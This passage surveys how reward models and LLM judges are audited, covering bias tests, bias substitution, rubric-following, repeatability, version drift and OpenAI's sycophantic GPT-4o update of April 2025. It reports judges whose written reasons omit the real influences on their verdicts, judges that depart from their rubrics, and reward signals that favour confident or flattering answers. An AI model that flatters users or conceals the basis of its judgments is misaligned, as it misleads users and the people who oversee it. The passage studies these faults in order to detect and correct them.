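Sun and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the original Llama 3.1. These reproduced the reward models' internal states well only in the first ten layers. In later layers the errors grew by orders of magnitude, probably because preference training had changed those layers more. Reused autoencoders are thus least reliable where a reward model differs most from its base model. Training a new autoencoder on the reward model itself, as Shi and colleagues did, avoids this problem but takes more work.

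### Biases in strong reward models

An examiner who suspects a bias can test for it directly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues did this with five reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026), including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2 and an older, weaker one for comparison.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made longer without becoming more or less correct. The short correct answers averaged 171 words and the padded versions 477. The older reward model showed the familiar bias and favoured the padded versions. Several newer ones had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

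To test for overconfidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five reward models scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer more often than not, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was the hedged one. Training a policy on such scores would tend to reward it for sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

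To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. A high benchmark rank offered limited protection, since the top-ranked model favoured the wrong answer 31% of the time and another strong model 58%.

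Two other biases had received little attention in reward models. Scores depended on where the correct option appeared in a list. They also correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. That correlation averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations, so style accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average and at most 16%. Even 1% may matter, because the training update can magnify small differences between similar answers.

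The researchers also tried to remove the biases with a simple edit. They averaged the reward model's final internal state over hedged answers and over direct answers, took the difference and scaled it to length 1. The result, p, is a direction that roughly represents hedging. They then removed the part of each new internal state h that lay along it:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

Because the score depends on h, the edit removes that direction's contribution to the score. The edit reduced the length and overconfidence biases in all five models and the position bias in three, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one percentage point.

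The method failed for sycophancy. Making a model less likely to favour a user's wrong suggestion also made it less likely to favour a right one, or made it worse in other ways. The models' representations of agreement with the user and of a good answer seem to overlap, so no single direction captures only sycophancy. With full access to the weights, the researchers could measure this bias precisely but still did not know how to fix it.

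All these tests depend on someone thinking of the bias first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to find unsuspected biases. A language model is given two answers that the reward model has scored, and it proposes specific behaviours that might explain the difference in score. Another model then rewrites both answers, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers used both passing and failing explanations to train the first model to make better proposals. The explanations are ordinary sentences, like rubrics fitted to a reward model's choices, but each one is also tested by rewriting the answers.

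That test is necessary because an explanation that sounds right is more likely than not to fail it. Even after training, the best explainer's proposals passed in both directions only 48% of the time, and GPT-4o's passed 36% on the same reward model. Some of these failures may come from clumsy rewriting.

From just 50 pairs of answers, the method found six suspicious patterns in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They include padding, needlessly formal wording, repeating the user's details back and mentioning loosely related topics. Two others seem at odds, since the model favoured both more forceful wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty, such as a percentage range. Fein and colleagues had found that reward models penalise plain admissions of doubt. A numerical range may avoid that penalty because it looks like expertise, although the two papers tested different models.

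He and colleagues then retrained the reward model on examples in which the worse answer showed these patterns. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the patterns. Finding them made more difference on a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data.

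### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Finding and removing a bias does not guarantee a better policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps with the same reward model that had led RewardBench 2. In some runs they subtracted a penalty of 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in the answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the policy became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

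The formula for the best achievable policy shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write a long answer, a short confident answer and a short hedged answer. Their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. After training, the probabilities are proportional to e², e¹ and e⁰, or about 67%, 24% and 9%. If a length penalty takes 2 points off the long answer's reward, the probabilities become about 21%, 58% and 21%. The short confident answer's share more than doubles, although its reward has not changed.

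Fein and colleagues had already measured a preference for blunt answers in this reward model, so an examiner with that result would have known about the bias. It did no visible harm in the runs without a length penalty, and the penalty appears to have made it matter. An examiner therefore can't tell from even a complete list of a reward model's biases which ones a policy will act on.

Auditors usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on that collection can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifted the problem to another trait or one that overcorrected, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in it. The score depends only on the answers in the collection, while the repair's success depends on the answers that the policy will write after training on the repaired reward. The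 researchers reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases in preference learning and found none that reported the evidence needed to rule out a shift to another trait.

Their remedy is to let a policy optimise the repaired reward model and then examine what it writes. They recommend using at least two policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Instead of fully training a policy, the examiner can sometimes sample many answers from it, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and check how the selected answers differ from ordinary ones. Fein and colleagues did this for their length edit with 64 answers per question. The correlation between length and reward shrank almost to zero on mathematics problems, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

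The training experiment shows that inspecting the reward model alone cannot rule out substitution. It does not establish how often substitution happens, because it used one policy and one reward model, with a blunt penalty instead of a careful internal edit.

### Using the same methods on a judge

None of these methods needs a grader trained as a reward model. The tests for length, overconfidence and sycophancy need only scores, as does the rewriting test in RewardExplainer, so a developer could run them on any judge that gives numerical grades.

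Methods that use internal states also carry over if the developer holds the judge's weights and the judge grades immediately. Consider a judge that, like Yue and Vance's, uses its probability of "Yes" relative to "No". A language model computes these probabilities from its final internal state h, using one list of learned weights for each word, so

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w_Yes − w_No) · h))

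The quantity (w_Yes − w_No) · h is a single number that depends on the internal state h in the same way an ordinary reward does. So an examiner can remove a direction from h, or follow the gradient back to the answer, just as with a reward model.

Sparse autoencoders might even work better on such a judge. The borrowed ones failed in the later layers of reward models because preference training had changed those layers. If a developer uses an open-weight judge as published, it has had no such extra training, and researchers have already released autoencoders for several popular open models. None of the papers above tested this on a judge, so the advantage is a reasonable guess.

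Exhaustive token search also works on a judge, but the judge has to grade each word separately. Christian and colleagues searched the vocabularies of ordinary language models by measuring which words the models would write as an answer. To learn which words a judge would reward, an examiner has to put each word in the grading prompt and read the grade. This takes 128,000 gradings per question, which is practical when each grading is one pass through the network.

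Such a search is much less practical when the judge writes out its reasoning before grading. Liu and colleagues recorded 980 tokens per grading for one of their judges, and at that length a single search would require about 125 million tokens of reasoning. The grade may also vary with the wording of the reasoning, and the gradient cannot pass directly through words that the judge samples at random.

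| Method | Access needed | Judge that grades immediately | Judge that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for a suspected bias | Scores | Works | Works, with repeated gradings |
| Rewriting answers to test an explanation | Scores | Works | Works, with repeated gradings |
| Exhaustive token search | Scores, cheaply | Works | Very expensive |
| Gradient search for longer answers | Weights | Works if the score comes from probabilities | No direct gradient |
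| Removing a direction from the internal state | Weights | Works | Possible, but the effect is spread over many tokens |
| Sparse autoencoders | Weights | Works, perhaps with existing autoencoders | Possible, but the effect is spread over many tokens |

Substitution is also a problem for judges. The proof by Lamparth and colleagues covers any grader that gives a numerical reward, including judges that apply rubrics. A developer who corrects a judge's bias by rewording its instructions therefore also has to check how a policy behaves under the corrected judge.

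## What a judge's rubric and written reasons reveal

A reward model outputs a number without a reason, so auditors have to run experiments to find out what raises or lowers it. A judge can grade by a written rubric and explain its verdict in ordinary sentences. This suggests that a judge is easier to audit, because anyone can read and check its criteria and reasoning. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics as interpretable and steerable "by construction".

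The argument assumes that the judge follows its rubric and that its written reasons are the ones that led to the verdict. But a judge can depart from its rubric, as any language model can depart from its prompt, and its critique (the written assessment that accompanies a verdict) may give plausible reasons for a verdict that had other causes.

### Rule-based rewards

In 2024, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI put written rules directly into a reward. Their paper, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, starts with a problem in human feedback. When comparing responses to users who talked about self-harm, some annotators had favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. A reward model trained on such comparisons can learn this preference even if no one wrote it down.

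The method breaks a set of safety guidelines into 21 propositions, each either true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's morals. A fixed language model reads the prompt and the answer and responds "yes" or "no" to each proposition. The probability of "yes" goes into a weighted sum:

total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Here R is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness, φ₁ is the probability that the first proposition is true, and w₁ is its weight. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the weights are 2 for refusing, −1 for judgmental language and −4 for forbidden content. A plain refusal with probabilities of 0.98, 0.05 and 0.01, in the same order, scores 1.96 − 0.05 − 0.04 = 1.87 on the rules. A scolding refusal with probabilities of 0.97, 0.90 and 0.01 scores 1.00. An examiner can see that judgmental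 language accounts for 0.85 of the 0.87 difference.

A fitting procedure sets the weights. The researchers wrote rules that rank answers to each kind of request. For example, a plain refusal may rank above a scolding one, and both above compliance. The procedure penalises every pair in which the better answer's total reward leads by less than 1. If the plain and scolding refusals have equal helpfulness scores, the penalty is 0.13, and fitting would mainly make the weight on judgmental language more negative.

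OpenAI released the fitting code, the prompts for the propositions and 518 answers that its researchers labelled by hand. An outsider can therefore dispute a proposition, relabel the answers, try another model as the grader and refit the weights. But the grader and the helpfulness reward model were internal to OpenAI, so outsiders cannot test either. The total reward is only partly readable because it includes the helpfulness reward model's score.

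Readers cannot tell from the released rules how well a grader applies them. OpenAI's largest grader matched the hand labels 93.6% of the time on average, from 99.6% for threatening language to 82.9% for whether the answer fully complied with the request. The smallest matched them 43.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On requests that the policy should answer, the reward built with the smallest grader ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons, compared with 1.5% for the largest. Because the researchers tuned the prompts on the hand-labelled set, accuracy on new answers may be lower.

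Written rules did help with one fault, the refusal of safe requests. The researchers' first reward model trained on human safety comparisons produced a policy that refused every safe request in their evaluation. Only after training did they trace this to the comparisons, which contained too few cases in which a refusal lost to a helpful answer. Rule-based rewards explicitly penalize refusing a safe request. Human evaluators found that the resulting policy wrongly refused 3% of safe requests, compared with 15% for a policy trained on the corrected human comparisons. However, it also produced unsafe content in 2.7% of cases, while the other policy produced none.

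### Writing a rubric for an existing reward model

ARGO is OpenAI's method for training a model to write rubrics that match an existing reward model. In each round, Sodhi and colleagues have a fixed reasoning judge apply each candidate rubric to pairs of answers that the reward model has scored. They then include the results of earlier attempts in the next round's prompt.

The aim is to find the rubric that minimises the average disagreement between two probabilities. If p is the reward model's probability that the first answer is better, and q is the judge's probability under the rubric, the disagreement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

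KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the reward model gives one answer a 0.8 probability of being better and the judge gives it 0.6, the divergence is about 0.09. If the judge gives it 0.2, the divergence is about 0.83. The divergence therefore penalizes a rubric slightly when the judge is somewhat less sure than the reward model, and heavily when the judge confidently prefers the other answer.

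Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts in OpenAI's policies. Rubrics learned from the first model reached about 76% agreement on pairs kept out of training, compared with about 64% for rubrics learned directly from those users' choices, probably because a reward model smooths out noise in individual choices.

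A top rubric for the ordinary users' reward model highly rewarded concrete output such as code and lists, "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It also rewarded accepting the user's premise in a confident tone and penalised declining to guess. The experts' reward model instead penalised invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. A third reward model, trained on the appearance of web pages, scored a page with a better layout but broken buttons higher than a plainer one.

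These are useful warnings, but 76% agreement leaves about a quarter of the choices unexplained, and a policy might exploit a preference that appears only in those choices. Sodhi and colleagues also do not know whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a learned rubric and training with the edited version would remove the corresponding behaviour from the policy.

The rubrics also became less explicit as they became more accurate. Early rubrics for the experts' reward model contained strict caps, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for an answer with invented citations. Later ones dropped most caps and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria. An examiner can tell from these later rubrics that accuracy and natural language both count, but not how much of one the judge will trade for the other.

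### The rule given and the rule followed

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, a paper from November 2026, describes a test of how judges make such trade-offs, using five pass-or-fail criteria. The instructions allow a judge to pick a winner only if that answer does better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If answer A meets only the first three criteria and answer B meets only the last two, the judge should decline to choose. Judges sometimes chose anyway. In 577 of these unsupported choices, the verdict stayed the same when the answers changed places. In all 577, the judges applied a rule of their own, picking the answer that met more criteria, which the instructions expressly forbade.

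Another test uses judges that score each criterion and then give an overall verdict. The examiner fits a formula that predicts the verdict from the criterion scores, then calculates how much of the variation in verdicts it explains. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites shares ranging from 10% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 74% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Some of the unexplained variation may be random, but the DeepSeek judge's criterion scores explain very little of its verdicts.

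A judge can fail to follow even a mechanical instruction. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), an OpenAI judge had to check answers for words on a list of more than 20 banned terms. It flagged words that were only related in meaning to banned ones, and sometimes quoted banned words that did not appear in the answer. The researchers audited 18 disputed verdicts from this judge and found one of these faults in 16. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports a similar failure in question answering. Judges that had been told to use a reference answer departed from it when it conflicted with their own knowledge.

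Parts of a rubric may have no effect on a judge's grades. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that when judges had the official answer, deleting the rubric's criteria and scoring levels made no measurable difference to their grades. An auditor would therefore have learned little about those judges from studying the criteria.

A judge can follow a different rule from the one it was given. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two answers, considering correctness and clarity. They took 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and added an invented date of writing to each answer. When the first answer was dated 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first in 72 pairs. When the researchers swapped the dates, it chose the first in 42. The answers were otherwise identical, so at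 least 30 verdicts depended on the dates.

GPT-4o's instructions covered correctness and clarity, but it also favoured recent answers. In its written reasons, it cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a date. Someone who read only the instructions and the reasons would have found no sign of this preference.

### Whether the critique determines the verdict

A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges with invented labels for an answer's date or source, or for its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. On the factual questions, four of the six never mentioned the dates in their reasons. Google's Gemma 3 27B mentioned them 46% of the time, but swapping the dates still shifted its choices by 37 percentage points. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B mentioned them 57% of the time, and its choices still shifted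 by 32 points.

On creative writing, Gemma's mentions of the influence fell to zero and Qwen's to 5%, but their choices still shifted by 31 and 29 points. A judge that mentions an influence on one kind of task may therefore leave it out on another. All six judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may mention such influences more often.

Researchers can also check whether a critique at least supports its verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, decide whether each critique justified its verdict. They call the share that passed critique-verdict consistency. On medical and scientific questions, judges that gave the verdict first were more consistent in seven of eight settings than judges that wrote the critique first. Policies trained with verdict-first judges also had the highest average scores in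 12 of 16 comparisons.

The critiques written after the verdict were more consistent with it, but they cannot have influenced it, because a language model writes one token after another. A judge could get a perfect consistency score by defending whatever it had already chosen. A low score is more informative, because a critique that contradicts its verdict probably did not determine that verdict. A 3-billion-parameter judge was substantially less consistent when asked to assess all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time.

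When the critique comes first it can affect the verdict, though not always for the better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared three ways of eliciting a verdict from five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

- The direct judge chose the better of two summaries and then explained its choice briefly.
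- The criteria judge first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- The evidence judge first wrote notes with quotations from the texts, without giving a verdict. It could not edit these notes afterwards, and had to base its scores on them alone.

In most tests the two summaries were paraphrases of each other. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program, then told the judge that the labels were the wrong way round. Direct judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases and criteria judges in 76% to 82%, but evidence judges did so in only 5% to 22%.

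Padding one summary with redundant text shifted the direct judges' verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. The shift was 9 to 14 points for the criteria judges and at most 2 for the evidence judges. Padding therefore swayed judges more when they were asked to reason under familiar headings and less when they had to give evidence before any preference. The experiment covered only summaries, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

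### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that judges comparing two answers could give correct verdicts with wrong critiques, whereas models solving mathematics problems rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

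*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' reasons with those of human experts. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the expert took to mean characters. The expert preferred answer B, noting that A left out the game's name, used unsuitable hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that B omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but made none of these four points. It praised B's emoji and the heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking their length. The larger model o3 counted the characters and made three of the four points. A policy trained with a judge like o3-mini could learn to state that its answers are within a limit even when they are not.

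The best of the 19 models tested reproduced only about 40% of the points that experts made. Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. The share of expert points it reproduced fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that merely praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the researchers instead rewarded the judge only if both its verdict and some of its reasons were right, the share of expert points it reproduced rose to 37%. A policy trained with that judge scored 69% on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 62% for one trained with the verdict-only judge.

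The researchers also tried rewarding the judge for its reasons alone. The judge then gave verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning, which shows that training can improve a judge's reasons without tying its verdicts to them.

Other teams also train judges on their reasons. *R-Align* (2026) likewise gives credit only when both the verdict and the critique pass a check, and *Judging the Justification* (2026) reports fewer unsupported claims and inconsistent arguments after such training. Better critiques help a reader who compares them with the answers. But a critique can match an expert's reasons without being the cause of the verdict. Testing for this requires changing something in the judge's input, such as a date label, and seeing whether the verdict and the critique change together.

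An examiner can also ignore the critiques and infer a judge's rule from its verdicts, much as ARGO does for a reward model. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) did this for judges that detect harmful content, and checked the extracted rules against individual verdicts. The rules closely matched the judges' behaviour, but participants in a user study struggled to understand them and gained only a marginally better grasp of how the judge decided.

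## Whether the same answer keeps the same score

Tests that swap date labels mean little if the judge often changes its verdict on an unchanged answer. A grader can be stable in three senses:

- It is repeatable if it gives an answer the same score when it grades that answer again.
- It is constant if its weights, prompt and settings stay the same from the start of a training run to the end.
- Its accuracy is steady if it grades unfamiliar kinds of answer as well as familiar ones.

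Freezing a grader makes it constant by definition. It also helps with repeatability by ruling out a new prompt or model as the reason for a changed score, but a frozen judge can still give the same answer different scores by chance. Its accuracy can also change, because the policy can start writing new kinds of answers.

### Why a score varies

Most judges generate text partly at random, so grading the same answer twice can produce different reasoning that leads to a different verdict. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each, with the same prompt and settings, on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

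Training depends on how answers to the same prompt compare, and small changes in score can alter that comparison. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight outputs for each of 39 tables in three rounds. All three scores were identical for 68.6% of the outputs, and an output's highest and lowest scores differed by only 2.6 points on average, with a maximum of 25. Yet the same outputs scored highest in all three rounds for only 41% of the tables.

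A developer can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. At the default temperature, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. At zero, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, which makes this a hard test. Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers between trials, so some of the differing verdicts may be due to order rather than chance.

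Zhang and colleagues found that judges repeated their own verdicts less reliably in seven of eight settings when they marked all of a rubric's criteria in one call. A 3-billion-parameter judge also became more lenient, especially towards criteria in the early and middle parts of the list, so the order of the criteria can affect the score too. Ratings from 0 to 10 were more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, partly because the researchers counted a change from 6 to 7 as 90% agreement and a change from true to false as no agreement.

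The wording of the prompt can also change the verdict. When Yagubyan reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the judges' majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Freezing the prompt removes this source of variation during a run, but it doesn't show which wording gives the better verdict.

Some variation remains even with a fixed prompt and a temperature of zero, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The company concludes that identical requests get different outputs mainly because the load, and therefore the batch size, varies (quoted in Willison, 2025).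 In one of its tests, 1,000 identical requests to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 80 different outputs (msuiche, *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*). All the outputs matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

A reward model computes its score in a single pass, so a rounding difference normally changes the score only slightly. In a judge that reasons first, the same difference can change which of two almost equally likely words it writes, and everything it writes afterwards may change too. Reward models are therefore more repeatable than most judges. This advantage comes from computing a number directly, so a judge also has it if the developer reads the score from the probabilities of its first word.

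### Averaging repeated votes

Developers can also make a judge more repeatable by asking it several times and averaging the results. Suppose a judge accepts an answer 75% of the time, and the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. If the votes are independent, the mean of n votes has a standard deviation of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / n)

Suppose a live judge votes for an answer 75% of the time, and the reward is the average of independent votes, each scored 0 or 1. The reward's standard deviation is 0.43 with one vote and 0.15 with eight. A single vote gives a reward of 0 a quarter of the time. With eight votes, the reward is from 0.625 to 0.875 about 79% of the time.

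The judge accepts a second, worse answer 50% of the time. The table shows how often it ranks the two answers correctly.

| Votes per answer | Better answer scores higher | Tie | Worse answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Most of the improvement comes from breaking ties. The worse answer still comes out ahead almost one time in ten.

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a spacecraft-trajectory problem five times each. A single grading had a reliability of 0.748, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between solutions rather than noise. The mean of five gradings had a reliability of 0.937. This matches the standard formula, which gives the mean of k gradings a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one grading. With r = 0.748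 and k = 5, this is 3.74 / 3.99 ≈ 0.937.

Close cases need many more votes. Yagubyan found that 11 votes were enough, on average, to match the majority of all 50 trials with 95% probability. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 votes were not enough. Each vote requires another call to the judge, and a training run may need millions of scores.

GRPO can also undo part of the benefit of averaging. When all the answers in a group are equally good, averaging shrinks the random differences between their rewards, but dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them again. The resulting changes to the model are random and tend to cancel over many updates, but they make training less efficient.

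Averaging votes does not remove consistent errors. If the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer 75% of the time, that answer's expected reward is 0.75 whether the judge votes once or eight times. The policy can learn to produce such answers in either case, and averaging only makes their reward less variable.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows that a judge's scores can be repeatable without being accurate. Twelve judges graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, at least three times each. One or two gradings were enough for a judge's scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, but the judges' correlations with human scores were only 0.47 to 0.56, partly because the human scores also contain errors. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge's average was 219 points above the harshest judge's, and more gradings by the same judge would not have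 closed that gap.

Combining several runs sometimes improves accuracy a little. Haldar and Hockenmaier had judges decide whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6%. Switching off random sampling made the judge give identical output every time, but its accuracy was 79.2%, no better than an ordinary single run.

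### New versions and silent changes

Replacing a judge with a newer version can change scores much more than rerunning the old one does. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and the average score moved by 19 to 133 points, in an unpredictable direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 45 points more generously than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points more harshly than Sonnet 4.5.

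A change in average severity is the easiest kind to correct. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of open-weight judges score machine-learning research proposals, and also found two changes that are harder to correct. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more generous on strong ones, so it reordered them. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its comments were still specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, but the final score had lost almost all of that information.

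After the Mistral update, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. Regrading with an unchanged version replaced about 45% of them on average, so the new version accounts for only part of the turnover. For Gemma, most of the turnover came from the change of version.

These changes would affect training in different ways:

- A uniform shift in severity has no effect on GRPO, which subtracts each group's mean, as long as one version grades the whole group. It does matter when part of the reward is fixed, such as the 0.5 that Yue and Vance gave for "I don't know".
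- A change in the order of answers alters which ones the update reinforces.
- A judge that gives nearly everything the same score leaves many groups with no signal, and the remaining groups can depend on a single stray point. If seven answers score 4 and one scores 5, the advantages are −0.38 and 2.65.

Sunkavalli studied updates with new names, as did Zhang and Yang. A developer can avoid those updates by continuing to use the old version. A judge can also change while its name stays the same. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers degraded answers from several Claude models. InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, that a server misconfiguration corrupted some outputs from three models, and that a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the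 company's public incident record, lists the incident as resolved on 17 September. A developer using one of these models as a judge could have received different grades during those weeks even though the model had not changed.

When a live judge's results change, it can be hard for its users to tell why. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used a dated version of GPT-4o to judge an agent that was learning which answering strategies to prefer. In May 2026, the preferences the agent learned on text tasks strongly affected those it learned on visual tasks in all eight runs. In June, the effect was exactly zero in all eight. Liu attributes this to an unannounced update by OpenAI. But Liu reached the model through a reseller, which could have made the change, and a result of exactly zero in every run could also come from a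 fault in the experiment. When Liu repeated the test through another service on 27 June, the effect was back. The episode is weak evidence that OpenAI altered the model, and the dated name was not enough to settle whether it had.

### A fixed judge on unfamiliar material

A judge can stay the same and still be much less accurate on new material. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rates code quality from 1 to 5. Wahi tuned the judge's prompt on 15 directories of code that senior engineers had scored, until the judge gave the same score as the engineers 80% of the time. With the same prompt, agreement on the full set of 54 repositories was 51.9%.

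The judge matched 12 of the 15 and then 28 of the 54. If it still matched the same 12, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The 80% figure was never strong evidence, because even without tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 52%. Choosing the prompt that did best on those 15 directories also biased the figure upward.

Errors in the labels may also have caused some of the drop. The engineers labelled only the 15 directories. A model labelled the other 39, after Wahi had tuned it to match the engineers' scores to within 0.3 points on average. The experiment therefore cannot show how often the judge would have agreed with people on the full set.

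Over four rounds, Wahi rewrote the judge's instructions to tighten the definitions, cap scores for certain defects and tell the judge to check its reasoning, but agreement on the full set fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. In the next round, Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%, a difference of five repositories in a single run. Zhang and colleagues had found that judges giving the verdict first usually trained better policies, so the best order may depend on the judge and the task.

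Zhang and Yang also found that a judge's performance depended on what it graded. Mistral Small 3.2 gave nearly every research proposal the same score, but it could still tell good code reviews from bad ones. A test on code reviews alone would not have revealed the problem. Frozen reward models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar answers, which is one reason developers retrain them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

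OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

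OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements of how much each change contributed.

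Adding a signal can reverse which of two answers scores higher, even if every grader is a frozen reward model. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the candid answer leads by 0.4. If the developer adds the two signals with equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.2. It wins whenever the thumbs signal has more than about 57% of the primary signal's weight.

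OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The comparison test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs feedback that OpenAI had added to the reward, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault in that feedback.

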